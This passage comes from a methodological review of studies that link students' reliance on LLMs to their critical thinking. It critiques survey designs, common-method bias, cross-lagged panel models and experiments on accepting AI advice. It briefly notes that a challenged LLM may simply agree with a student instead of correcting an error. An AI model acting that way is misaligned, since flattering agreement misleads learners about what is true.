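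Studies with larger samples found weaker correlations. In *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students*, Siva, Jeyam and Gandhi (2026) invited 1,000 students at a medical college in Tamil Nadu, India, and 722 replied. The 695 who had used generative AI completed the 11-item Generative AI Dependency Scale and a 20-item questionnaire about their habits of thought. The two scores correlated at −0.25. After adjustment for age, gender, year of study and residence, the standardised coefficient was −0.13. Each extra point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with a score 1.5 points lower on the thinking questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 100. Dependence and the four other variables together explained 6.7% of the variation in thinking scores.

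The Dependency Scale partly measures harm, but this doesn't seem to explain its negative correlation with critical thinking. The part on negative consequences had the weakest correlation (−0.16), and the part on withdrawal had the strongest (−0.27).

Adjusting for age and gender can't explain most of the drop from −0.25 to −0.13, because both are only weakly related to dependence. A more likely reason is that −0.25 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only people's rank order, while the adjusted figure comes from a method that assumes a straight-line relationship and is sensitive to extreme answers.

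The difference is larger in *Self-Reported Artificial Intelligence Overdependence, Critical-Thinking Disposition, and Social Well-Being* (2026), for which Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues surveyed 200 health sciences students in the United Arab Emirates with scales they wrote themselves. Overdependence on AI and critical-thinking disposition had a Spearman correlation of −0.33 but a Pearson correlation of −0.15. Critical thinking and social well-being had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 and a Pearson correlation of 0.73.

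A few careless respondents could produce both gaps. Someone who ticked "strongly agree" throughout would score 2.6 standard deviations above average on overdependence and 5.5 above average on critical thinking. Four such people among 200 would raise the Pearson correlation of overdependence with critical thinking by about 4 × 2.6 × 5.5 / 200 ≈ 0.29, and with well-being by even more. Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues kept all 200 questionnaires. If a few were filled in this way, −0.33 is the better estimate.

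One survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates, by Yan and colleagues, found that those who used generative AI more rated their critical thinking higher, with a correlation of +0.24. Its questionnaire treats considering one's elders' views as part of critical thinking. The link almost disappeared (0.07) once the model included "feedback literacy", a student's rating of how well they understand, judge and act on AI feedback. Yan and colleagues infer that AI use helps students who develop this skill. But students who rate themselves as good judges of AI feedback presumably also rate themselves as good thinkers, whether or not AI taught them anything.

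Yan and colleagues' result contradicts that of Choudhuri and colleagues most directly on reflection. Both teams took items from a questionnaire on reflective thinking by the education researcher David Kember. In North America, students who used AI more scored lower on those items, while in China they scored higher on the questionnaire as a whole (+0.26). Kember's questionnaire also includes items on habitual action, or acting without thinking, which should go with low reflection. In the Chinese data, habitual action rises and falls with the other three parts, with a loading of 0.88. Unless Yan and colleagues reversed the scores on those items, many students must have agreed both that they act out of habit and that they reflect deeply, which would be a sign that they agreed with items regardless of content.

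### What Gerlich measured

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, reports the strongest link between AI use and critical thinking. He recruited 666 people in Britain through social media, almost half of whom held doctorates. He writes that his instrument drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, and The Decoder, a technology news site, accordingly reported that the scores came from standardised tests.

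The questionnaire in Gerlich's appendix measures critical thinking with eight questions that people answered about themselves on six-point scales, and none has a right answer. One asks how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news, and another how often they compare several sources. Four of the eight concern information from AI tools, such as how often the person questions the motives behind it, so someone who rarely uses AI can only guess. The section on AI use also includes a question about cross-checking information from AI tools, which is almost the same as one of the critical-thinking questions.

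Gerlich reports his main result, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking, as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next, and doesn't explain the difference. His regression suggests that −0.68 is wrong. It predicts critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms, and has an R² of 0.244, which means that together they explain about 24% of the variation. If the correlation were −0.68, AI use alone would explain 46%, and adding predictors cannot reduce that share. The R² is also the square of 0.494, the correlation he reports between AI use and a single item on how often people evaluate their sources. The −0.49 may therefore be the correlation with that item and not with the eight-item critical thinking score.

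Other parts of the analysis are no more reliable. In the regression, people who rely on AI for decisions score higher on critical thinking, and those who do more deep thinking score lower, even though Gerlich also reports a positive correlation (+0.35) between deep thinking and critical thinking. A second model, a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees), explained 37% of the variation in critical thinking, but only 12% when Gerlich tested it on people whose data had not been used to train it.

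In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table on deep-thinking activities that had duplicated the table on critical thinking. He states that his conclusions are unaffected. The new table still has the same figures for education as the critical-thinking table, although the two tables cover different outcomes. Those figures would mean that education explains more than three-quarters of the variation in critical thinking, while the correlation of 0.34 he reports elsewhere implies about 12%. Gerlich also describes the critical-thinking table as evidence on AI use, but it has no row for AI use.

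*Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, an item from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a blogger's criticisms of Gerlich's article: the sample is unrepresentative, the survey measures beliefs rather than performance, and many items that supposedly measure different things are redundant. The appendix supports the second and third criticisms. None of this establishes the headline's allegation that AI wrote the article. If the correlation of −0.49 is right, Gerlich's survey shows that people who describe themselves as heavier users of AI also describe themselves as less careful about sources, but not that they reason worse.

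### Studies that used a test

Tests with right answers are better evidence of skill, but few surveys include one. *Pengaruh Ketergantungan AI Generatif terhadap Kemampuan Berpikir Kritis Mahasiswa* reports on 362 Indonesian students who completed the Generative AI Dependency Scale and a 16-item test based on Facione's account of critical thinking. More dependent students did worse on the test. Dependence, gender, age and frequency of AI use together explained 5.3% of the variation in scores, so the correlation between dependence and scores could be no stronger than −√0.053 ≈ −0.23.

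The students took the test online and could have asked an LLM for the answers. The most dependent students were presumably the most likely to do so, which would have raised their scores and made the link look weaker than it is.

Dziubanovska and Maslii gave 210 Ukrainian students an adapted Watson–Glaser test and asked how often they used AI for their studies. More than half said several times a week. But they left frequency out of their analysis and focused on how students treat the AI's answers. Test scores correlated at 0.59 with how often students said they checked those answers, 0.39 with consulting teachers or classmates, and 0.28 with doubting what the AI said.

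The association with doubt became negative in a model that contained all three habits, where students who doubted more were less likely to be among the top scorers (odds ratio 0.77). Dziubanovska and Maslii conclude that doubt without checking reflects uncertainty rather than critical judgement. However, this coefficient, unlike a simple correlation, compares students who doubt more with students who doubt less but check and consult just as often. There may be few such students if doubting usually leads to checking, so a small negative coefficient could easily be chance.

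In an interview study of 22 people by Bari and colleagues, those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to get fewer reasoning questions right (a correlation of −0.36). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.68 to +0.07, so there may be no link. Only 20 of the 22 said they had answered the questions without AI.

| Study | People | Measure of AI use or reliance | Measure of critical thinking | Correlation |
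|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 299 | Routine use | Self-rated | −0.41 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 142 | Dependence | Self-rated | −0.44 |
| Siva and colleagues | 695 | Dependence | Self-rated | −0.25 (ranks) |
| Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues | 200 | Overdependence | Self-rated | −0.15 (ranks: −0.33) |
| Gerlich | 666 | Use | Self-rated | −0.49 or −0.68 |
| Yan and colleagues | 421 | Use | Self-rated | +0.24 |
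| *Pengaruh Ketergantungan AI Generatif terhadap Kemampuan Berpikir Kritis Mahasiswa* | 362 | Dependence | Test | Negative, at most 0.23 in size |
| Dziubanovska and Maslii | 210 | Checking AI answers | Test | +0.59 |
| Bari and colleagues | 22 | Reduced patience | Test | −0.36 |

Weighting the six self-rated studies by size gives an average correlation of about −0.26, or −0.17 without Gerlich's. This average is not very informative, because the correlations differ by up to 0.7. Chance alone would move most of them by less than 0.1 in either direction, so much of the variation must come from what the researchers asked and whom they asked.

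### Shared answering styles

Common-method bias is all or part of a correlation that arises because both scores come from the same person answering the same questionnaire. Suppose students differ in how readily they agree with any statement, and their scores for AI use and critical thinking each correlate at 0.4 with this tendency. The tendency then explains 0.4² = 16% of the variation in each score, and the two scores correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 even if AI use has nothing to do with critical thinking.

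The direction of the bias depends on the response style. Students who agree with everything report more AI use and more critical thinking, which pushes the correlation upwards. This could explain the positive correlation that Yan and colleagues found, since loadings of 0.49 would be enough to produce all of it. In the other surveys, the same habit would make a real negative link look weaker than it is.

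A response style can produce a spurious negative correlation only if it raises one score and lowers the other. The wish to look like a good student does this, because questioning evidence sounds admirable and leaning on AI does not. If critical thinking scores load +0.4 on this wish and reliance scores load −0.4, the spurious correlation is −0.16. That matches the Pearson correlation from the United Arab Emirates and is about two-thirds of the one among the Indian medical students.

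The stronger correlations are harder to explain by response style alone. To produce a correlation of −0.41 on its own, a style would need loadings of magnitude 0.64 on both scores, which is high for a habit of answering. If the magnitude were 0.4, the correlation after removing the style would be (−0.41 + 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ −0.30.

Yuan and colleagues mention two other sources of shared error, the desire to be consistent and mood. A student who has just admitted that she relies on AI may describe her thinking to match, and a student who feels she is failing a course may judge all her study habits harshly that day.

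Some surveys ask students whether AI has harmed their thinking, so the causal link rests on the students' own judgment. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (Manikonda, Si and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 students in AI-related courses at an American university. Those who turned to AI before thinking for themselves reported more negative effects from it, and one item in the score for negative effects is harm to critical thinking. The link was stronger among students who said they evaluated the AI's output carefully, but they may have been better at noticing harm.

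### Why passing Harman's test proves little

Researchers often check for this problem with Harman's single-factor test. They put every questionnaire item into one factor analysis and look at how much of the variation the first factor explains. If that share exceeds a limit, usually 50% or 40%, they conclude that a shared method may have distorted the results. The first factor explained 26.6% of the variation in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, 24.4% in Yuan and colleagues' and 21.5% in Yan and colleagues', so all three surveys passed.

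A badly biased survey can pass too. Imagine one with four scales of eight items each, which measure four entirely unrelated things. Every item loads 0.6 on its own construct and 0.4 on a shared answering style. Items on the same scale then correlate at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and items on different scales at 0.4² = 0.16. The first factor explains

(1 + 7 × 0.52 + 24 × 0.16) / 32 ≈ 26.5%

of the variation, almost exactly the figure for Choudhuri and colleagues and far below either limit. Yet any two of the four scale scores correlate at about 0.28, although the things they measure have no connection. The scores correlate more strongly than single items because averaging eight items cancels much of their random error but none of the style. The result is the same in size if the style raises some scales and lowers others. To fail the test, a survey would need a style that dominated nearly every answer.

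Yuan and colleagues are more careful about this than most. They report that their survey passed the test, but they warn that measuring the variables by self-report could still have inflated the correlations, and they ask readers to be cautious about the size of those correlations.

As a second check, Yan and colleagues added a common method factor to their model. The fit got worse, which they took as a sign that a shared method does not explain their data. But adding a factor can't increase the misfit of an otherwise unchanged model, because the software can always set the factor's loadings to zero. The published fit figures imply that the misfit rose considerably, so something else must have changed between the two models, and the check provides no evidence about bias.

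It's more useful to look for the bias directly by adding a few questions on a subject that should have nothing to do with AI or thinking, such as satisfaction with the local buses. If the answers correlate with both scores, a shared answering style is the likely reason, and the size of those correlations gives a rough estimate of the bias. Better still, researchers can take the two scores from different sources, such as the tool's own logs for AI use and a supervised test for critical thinking.

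### Unreliable measures hide real links

Random error has the opposite effect from a shared style. It always pulls a correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is −0.30 and the two questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, measurement error will reduce the correlation in the survey to about −0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ −0.22. Squaring this figure suggests that reliance explains 5% of the variation in critical thinking, when the true correlation gives 9%.

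The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Choudhuri and colleagues report alphas of 0.90 for AI use and 0.70 for critical thinking, so their observed correlation of −0.41 would correspond to a true one of about −0.52. For the Indian medical students, the correction is smaller, from −0.25 to −0.28, because both questionnaires were more reliable. The Indonesian test result probably needs a larger correction. If that test had a reliability of 0.64, like the Chinese skills test in the lockdown study, and the dependence scale had a reliability of 0.9, the observed −0.23 would correspond to a true correlation of −0.30.

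These corrections assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A shared answering style breaks that assumption, and the correction then enlarges the bias along with any real correlation. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a spurious correlation of −0.16 would become −0.21. Researchers who suspect both problems should remove the effect of the shared style before correcting for unreliability.

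The formula also implies that two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The Ukrainian test's implied alpha of about 0.15 would limit its correlation with any questionnaire item to about √0.15 ≈ 0.39, well below the reported 0.59. A low alpha doesn't prove there was an error, but the gap is another reason to doubt that correlation.

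### Odd numbers in the survey of 299 students

Choudhuri and colleagues report more detail than most teams, which makes it possible to compare their figures with one another. Several don't agree.

The path from AI use to need for understanding is −0.21, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from +0.09 to +0.34 and so excludes the coefficient. The path from trust through use to need for understanding has the same problem, with a coefficient of −0.13 and an interval from +0.07 to +0.20. Both coefficients would fall within their intervals if they were positive. That would mean students who use AI more are more eager to understand why things work.

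A sign error is more likely. The direction of a latent score is arbitrary in this kind of analysis, and the software can flip it. Choudhuri and colleagues also divided the students into four groups by AI use. The median need for understanding fell from the lightest users to the heaviest, which supports the negative sign.

Other intervals have different errors. The path from trust through use to reflection is −0.39, but its interval, −0.54 to −0.45, excludes that estimate. The interval for the main result on critical thinking, −0.46 to −0.38, is too narrow. A correlation of −0.41 among 299 people has a standard error of about 0.05, so the interval should run from roughly −0.50 to −0.31. The link is still clearly negative, but its size is less certain than Choudhuri and colleagues report.

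The R² values are also too high. AI use is the only predictor of each habit in the diagram, so each R² should equal the square of the path coefficient. That gives 0.44 for reflection, 0.04 for need for understanding and 0.17 for critical thinking, but the reported values are 0.65, 0.16 and 0.19. The model therefore appears to explain about four times as much of the variance in need for understanding as it can.

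The heterotrait-monotrait ratios, which are roughly correlations corrected for measurement error, provide a separate check on the path coefficients. They are 0.81 between use and reflection, 0.59 between use and critical thinking, and 0.23 between use and need for understanding. Correcting the path coefficients for unreliability gives similar values of 0.78, 0.52 and 0.23. The three main coefficients are therefore probably about the right size, and the errors are mostly in the figures reported with them.

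The same ratios cast doubt on the claim that trust affects the three habits entirely through AI use. If it did, the ratio between trust and reflection should be about 0.58, the product of the ratios between trust and use (0.73) and between use and reflection (0.81). It is 0.84, higher than the ratio between use and reflection. Students who trust AI more describe themselves as less reflective, and their use of it accounts for only part of that.

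Choudhuri and colleagues also conclude that students who enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers are more prone to disengage. They report an indirect path of −0.14 from confidence with computers, through AI use, to critical thinking. An indirect path should equal the product of its parts. Confidence predicts AI use at 0.14 or less, and AI use predicts critical thinking at −0.46 or weaker, so the indirect path can't be stronger than about −0.06. They also didn't test whether the same amount of AI use goes with a larger drop in critical thinking among confident students. Their results show at most that confident students use AI more.

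The weak relation between need for understanding and critical thinking, with a ratio of 0.07, matters most for the theory. It is reassuring in one respect, because a strong answering style throughout the questionnaire would have made these two scores correlate as well, as the scales in the imaginary survey do. But the theory treats both as parts of cognitive engagement, which routine AI use supposedly wears down, so students who had lost one habit should usually have lost the other. Their separate links with AI use would by themselves produce a correlation of about 0.21 × 0.41 ≈ 0.09, so the two habits seem to have nothing else in common. The data better fit the narrower claim that students who use AI a lot report less reflection on their coursework and, to a smaller extent, less questioning of what they read.

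## Working out which comes first: studies that follow the same learners

Students who rely on LLMs more tend to rate their own thinking as less critical, which has three possible explanations. Reliance may weaken critical thinking, as Choudhuri and colleagues argue. People who already think less critically may rely on LLMs more, a possibility that PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* raises about Gerlich's survey. Or something else may cause both. For example, a student with two jobs, weak grades and no interest in statistics might hand her exercises to an LLM and think carelessly about them, even if LLMs had no effect on her thinking.

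If reliance on LLMs harms students, a university can protect them by restricting LLMs. But if students turn to LLMs because they are already struggling, a restriction takes away help without addressing their difficulties. To find out which comes first, researchers use panel studies, which survey the same people several times.

### Evidence that weaker thinkers rely more

Need for cognition is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, measured it in students at a Chinese university at the start of a semester. Four weeks later they asked the same students about problematic AI use, for example whether they found it hard to stop. Of the 580 students who answered the first survey, 452 remained in the analysis. Students in the analysis with less need for cognition tended to report more problematic use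 (a correlation of −0.28).

Kong and colleagues propose that such students feel relief when AI solves a hard task, start using AI to avoid difficulty, and then lose control of their use. The three links have coefficients of −0.41, 0.45 and 0.30. Their product is about −0.06, so this chain accounts for only a fifth of the correlation.

Kong and colleagues measured each variable only once, so the four-week gap between surveys doesn't establish which came first. All the students already used generative AI for their studies at least once a week, and some may have had trouble controlling their use before the first survey. Still, psychologists regard need for cognition as a fairly stable trait, so a lasting dislike of mental effort seems more likely to lead to heavy AI use than to result from a few semesters of it.

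If poor critical thinking leads to over-reliance, teaching that improves critical thinking should reduce it. Hou and colleagues tested this with 226 students, some of whom took a version of a problem-solving course designed to promote critical thinking. These students used AI less thoughtlessly and adopted less of its output than the comparison group. But their ratings of their own critical thinking didn't rise significantly more, so the course may have changed how they used AI without changing how well they think.

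Liu and colleagues' survey of graduate students points the other way. They expected weaker critical thinkers to be more prone to anxious dependence on AI. They sorted the students into four groups by time pressure, anxiety about research, expected benefit from AI, and dependence. The most dependent group, 40% of the sample, was also anxious and short of time. A student's odds of being in this group rather than the average one nearly tripled with each extra point on a five-point self-rating of critical thinking. Across the whole sample, critical thinking and dependence correlated at +0.31. But the critical-thinking score correlated at 0.83 with self-rated research creativity, so it may mostly measure how highly students think of themselves.

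### Common causes

A confounder is a variable that influences both reliance and critical thinking. If it is the only reason the two are related, their correlation equals the product of its correlations with each of them. Researchers can therefore check for confounding by any variable they measured. In Kong and colleagues' data, academic stress correlates at −0.10 with need for cognition and at 0.30 with problematic use. The product is −0.03, so stress explains about a tenth of the correlation between need for cognition and problematic use.

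Confounding explains much more of Liu and colleagues' result. Students who expect AI to improve their work depend on it more (r = 0.47) and rate their critical thinking higher (r = 0.49). Those two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.23 between dependence and critical thinking. The observed correlation is 0.31, and it falls to about 0.10 among students with equal expectations. Expectations may reflect optimism, a taste for technology or a habit of agreeing with statements, any of which could raise scores for expectations, dependence and critical thinking.

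Grades are the most obvious confounder, since weak students might both rely on AI and think less critically. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* adjusted for grades, year of study, gender, AI training and frequency of AI use, and still found a coefficient of −0.38 between dependence and critical thinking, so grades don't explain that link. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and this study did not adjust for workload, confidence or motivation.

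### The cross-lagged panel model

The usual way to analyse a panel is the cross-lagged panel model, which can be drawn as four boxes in a square. The two on the left might hold each student's scores for reliance and critical thinking in September, and the two on the right their scores on the same measures in December.

- A horizontal arrow runs from each September score to the December score on the same scale. These two arrows allow for the fact that a student who questioned claims in September probably still does in December.
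- Two diagonal arrows, the cross-lagged paths, run from September reliance to December critical thinking and from September critical thinking to December reliance.
- A curved line joins the two September scores, because they were already correlated when the study began. Another joins the parts of the December scores that the arrows leave unexplained, which allows for events such as an exam period that affect both.

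The path from reliance to critical thinking compares students who had the same critical-thinking score in September but relied on LLMs to different degrees. If the heavier users score lower in December, the path is negative. With R for reliance, C for critical thinking and r for a correlation, its standardised value is

path = (r(R₁,C₂) − r(R₁,C₁) × r(C₁,C₂)) / (1 − r(R₁,C₁)²)

This looks like a fair comparison, but it goes wrong when students differ in lasting ways. Suppose that half the variation in each score reflects a student's usual level and half is temporary, such as mood or a misread question. Usual reliance and usual critical thinking correlate at −0.5, perhaps because of schooling, and neither ever affects the other. Each score then correlates at 0.5 with its later self, and any reliance score correlates at −0.25 with any critical-thinking score, whichever came first. The path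 is

(−0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.0625) ≈ −0.13

With 400 students, the path from reliance to critical thinking would be −0.13, about three times its standard error, and a researcher would report that reliance lowers critical thinking. The path in the other direction would also be −0.13.

A single September score is an imperfect guide to a student's usual level. If a heavy LLM user and a light user both score 3.5 for critical thinking in September, the heavy user probably scored above her usual level, because heavy users usually score lower. Her December score will therefore tend to drop. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* explains several published findings in this way, without assuming that either variable affects the other.

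Such false effects are common in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested random pairs of variables from a large panel, using only pairs with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70, and found a significant "causal effect" in 98% of them. These effects were typically larger than those in published research. A significant cross-lagged path between AI reliance and critical thinking is therefore almost guaranteed, and by itself is only weak evidence that one affects the other.

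### Adding random intercepts

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed how lasting differences between people distort the paths and proposed a model that separates them out, now called the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits every score into the student's usual level, which is the random intercept, and her deviation from that level at each survey. A student who usually scores 3.0 for reliance but scores 3.6 in April has a deviation of +0.6. The paths connect only the deviations. This changes the question to whether a student who relies on LLMs more than usual at one survey falls below her usual level of critical thinking by the next. The model requires at least three waves of data.

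Students' usual levels accounted for 38% to 47% of the variation in scores in *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching*, a three-wave study of students who received AI feedback. The model also removes some of the common-method bias in single surveys. A student who always ticks "agree" has high usual levels on every scale, but that habit does not affect her deviations from them.

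Statisticians disagree about when the extra step is necessary. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, used simulated data to show that the ordinary model very often finds effects that don't exist and sometimes underestimates real ones. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that adjusting for measured confounders is often a defensible alternative. For studies of LLM use, Lucas's advice seems safer, since few surveys measure motivation, workload and earlier ability well enough.

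Random intercepts remove only lasting differences between students. If a thesis deadline makes a student rely more on the tool and work less carefully in the same month, it can still look as if one change caused the other. The model can also miss real harm if a student lost the habit of questioning before the first survey, because her low scores are then treated as her usual level.

### What the panels found

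*From Tool to Crutch* surveyed 356 PhD students at nine Chinese universities three times between March 2024 and January 2025. Students who depended more on AI later reported lower academic self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to study (−0.17 to −0.24), and less innovation, meaning they planned and pursued fewer new research ideas (−0.25 to −0.27). Lower self-efficacy explained little of the drop in innovation (the indirect path through it was only −0.03).

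These paths are larger than the false one in the example. For an ordinary cross-lagged model to produce −0.25 from lasting differences alone, students' usual dependence and usual innovation would have to correlate at about −0.8, which is hard to believe. Students probably did change during those ten months, but AI need not have been the cause. A doctoral project that is going badly could make a student turn to AI and also stop pursuing new ideas. Neither outcome is critical thinking, since a student can lose confidence and still judge evidence well.

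In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) tested both directions using a model with random intercepts. They surveyed undergraduates in Chinese language and literature at three universities in February, April, September and November 2025. The analysis included 387 students, 298 of whom answered all four surveys. Six items measured how far students let AI do their creative writing, and seven measured their confidence in writing poems, prose and stories themselves.

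When students' confidence fell below its usual level, their reliance tended to be above its usual level at the next survey (−0.28). The path from reliance to later confidence was much weaker (−0.085) and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). With a standard error of 0.048, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.01. The path was −0.10 and statistically significant among the 298 students who answered every survey, so this result is borderline.

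Du and Yu simulated their own study to see what it could have detected. If reliance lowers confidence by the amount they estimated, a study like theirs would find a significant effect only 53% of the time, so they conclude that they can't tell from their data whether reliance erodes confidence. Their finding that low confidence comes before reliance is much firmer, because an effect of that size was detected in every simulation.

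Adding random intercepts hardly changed the estimates here. Applying the formula for the ordinary model, which lacks them, to the correlations between the first two waves gives −0.23 for the path from confidence to reliance and −0.11 for the reverse. Over the year, the class's average reliance stayed between 2.96 and 2.97 out of 5, and its average confidence between 3.21 and 3.23. A general loss of confidence would have lowered the second average, unless the writing courses were building confidence at the same rate.

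*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question because it measured critical thinking repeatedly, although by self-report. The study followed 372 Chinese medical students through 12 months of hospital training, in which senior doctors supervised their use of an AI diagnosis system. The students answered questionnaires at the start, after six months and after twelve. Greater participation in AI-assisted diagnosis predicted higher self-rated critical thinking later (path coefficients of 0.23 and 0.22 over the two intervals), more strongly than critical thinking predicted later participation (0.09 and 0.08). Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised AI use is associated with growth in critical thinking, partly because students learn to judge the AI's output.

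Their own correlation table contradicts this. Critical thinking at six months correlates at 0.27 with participation at the start, but most of that is explained by critical thinking at the start, with which it correlates at 0.68. A regression on the published correlations, with earlier participation, critical thinking and AI literacy as predictors, reproduces the paths from critical thinking to participation almost exactly, at 0.09 and 0.08. For the paths from participation to critical thinking, it gives about 0.06 and −0.02, far below the reported 0.23 and 0.22. Yang and colleagues also adjusted for age, gender and grades, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the other two paths match without those adjustments.

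The study is therefore weak evidence that AI use improves critical thinking. It is slightly better evidence against a large decline, since average critical-thinking scores rose from 4.23 to 4.78 while AI use increased. Supervised hospital training presumably improves students' judgement anyway, and nobody compared these students with others who trained without AI. We can also infer little from the study about students who use LLMs for homework with no one to question why they accept the answers.

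Only one of these panels used a test of critical thinking. *Three-wave cross-lagged model on the correlations between critical thinking skills* (2024) gave 204 learners of English a critical-thinking test, a questionnaire on self-directed learning, and a writing task with AI. Critical thinking and self-directed learning each predicted the other over time, but each was linked to AI-assisted writing in one direction only. The paper presents critical thinking as something learners bring to writing with AI, and suggests that using the tools critically can reduce over-reliance. However, the writing task measured how well learners wrote with AI, not how much they relied on it, so a high score doesn't indicate over-reliance. The sample was also too small to detect a small effect on thinking.

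These studies establish little about whether reliance affects critical thinking or the reverse. The best-designed study supports the view that struggling students turn to AI, but it measured confidence. The study with the largest negative path coefficients measured confidence and innovation. None of the studies combined random intercepts with a test of critical thinking.

### How large and how long a panel would need to be

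Du and Yu also estimated how many students a study like theirs would need. Detecting a strong path, such as the one from confidence to reliance, takes only 150 students, but an 80% chance of detecting a path of −0.085 takes about 700. The number rises with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large would take nearly 3,000. Du and Yu lost 23% of their students between February and November, so a team would need to recruit about 900 students to end up with 700 complete records.

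It is harder to decide how long a study should last. Low confidence could lead a student to use an LLM the same evening, while any loss of skill from missed practice presumably builds up over many assignments. A short panel study would then detect the first effect and miss the second, even if both were real. Yuan and colleagues suggest three waves across one semester to test whether dependence comes before a decline in critical thinking. Three waves is the minimum for a random-intercept model, but one semester is probably too short. Following students for two or three years, with a wave each semester, would give a slow decline time to appear.

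Adding more waves doesn't make up for poor measures. A panel study needs supervised tests and usage logs as much as a single survey does, with new test questions at each wave so that students can't answer from memory. Researchers should also measure workload and confidence at each wave, because random intercepts cannot remove the effect of a term in which workload suddenly rises and confidence falls.

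## Measuring whether learners check what the AI says

Verification means checking an LLM's output against another source, or against one's own reasoning, before accepting it. In experiments that plant wrong answers, people accept between 8% and 80% of them, depending largely on how the researchers set up the task. Surveys suggest that people check more often than these experiments indicate.

### What people say about checking

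Terzimehić and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Sublime and Renna of 395 students aged 13 and over. About two-thirds of those aged 13 to 16 used LLMs, but only 20% revised the output, a share that rose with age to as much as 50%. Revising is a poor measure of checking, because a student can reword an answer to hide where it came from without asking whether it is true, and a student who checks an answer and finds it correct has nothing to revise.

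University students in more recent surveys describe themselves as careful. Manikonda and colleagues asked 118 students in spring 2026 how well and how often they evaluate AI output, for example by checking its sources and logic. The average was 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 4, the highest of the survey's 13 measures. The score combines students' confidence in their ability to evaluate with how often they do it, so a confident student who seldom checks can still score well. The average is also only one standard deviation below the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish careful students from careless ones.

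Terzimehić and colleagues call it paradoxical that respondents who distrust LLMs' answers also use them to check facts. The two can be compatible, since a person might sensibly check a rumour with a well-read friend who is sometimes wrong. It becomes a problem when the learner stops searching after the LLM replies, or uses the same LLM to check its own answer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' accounts of AI errors, points out that a student who challenges an LLM can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or is just agreeing with her.

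The students in that analysis described catching errors that are easy to verify, such as references that do not exist. The paper infers that they miss subtler errors in subjects they don't know well, where they most need help. Students can't report those errors in a survey because they never noticed them. A learner who notices three of 20 errors will remember only those three, and will honestly report that she catches the AI's mistakes.

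### The two-step advice task

Most experiments on AI advice use a two-step task in which the learner answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, summarised the results of such tasks in two ratios, which later experiments such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also use.

The ratios leave out every question on which the learner's first answer matches the AI's, because keeping that answer could be reliance on either. That leaves the questions on which the learner was right and the AI wrong, or the reverse:

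relative AI reliance = times she switched to the AI's correct answer / questions on which she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her own correct answer / questions on which she was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a student's first answer is wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 16 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 16/20 = 0.80. On another 10 questions, her first answer is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.40. She over-relies on the AI on the other 6.

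Neither ratio means much alone, because a learner who accepts everything scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and one who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Comparing how often a learner switches to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong is more informative. This student switches 80% of the time when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the gap of 20 percentage points is a rough measure of how well she tells good advice from bad.

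On these 30 questions, the advice raises her score from 10 to 20, but the AI alone would also have scored 20. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone, so her reliance does not qualify.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier that was wrong on half the reviews shown. Without any explanation of the advice, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72, meaning that people switched to the advice 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although the researchers interpret the 0.72 as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. When the software highlighted the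 words behind its judgement, people switched 39% of the time when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, a slightly better result.

The task probably underestimates over-reliance in everyday learning because it makes learners commit to an answer first, which gives them a reason to defend it. A student who opens an LLM at the start of an exercise has no answer of their own to defend.

Shodunke and Olayemi (2026), in *Trust and Cognitive Shifts*, adapted the task to open-ended questions, such as whether people can really understand infinity. They asked 21 engineering students to write an answer, showed them a response from the AI tool they trusted most, and let them revise. The students changed their answers only twice in 45 opportunities. Shodunke and Olayemi see this as a sign of independent thinking, but keeping the first answer was also easier, since rewriting a paragraph takes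 effort and the questions carried no marks.

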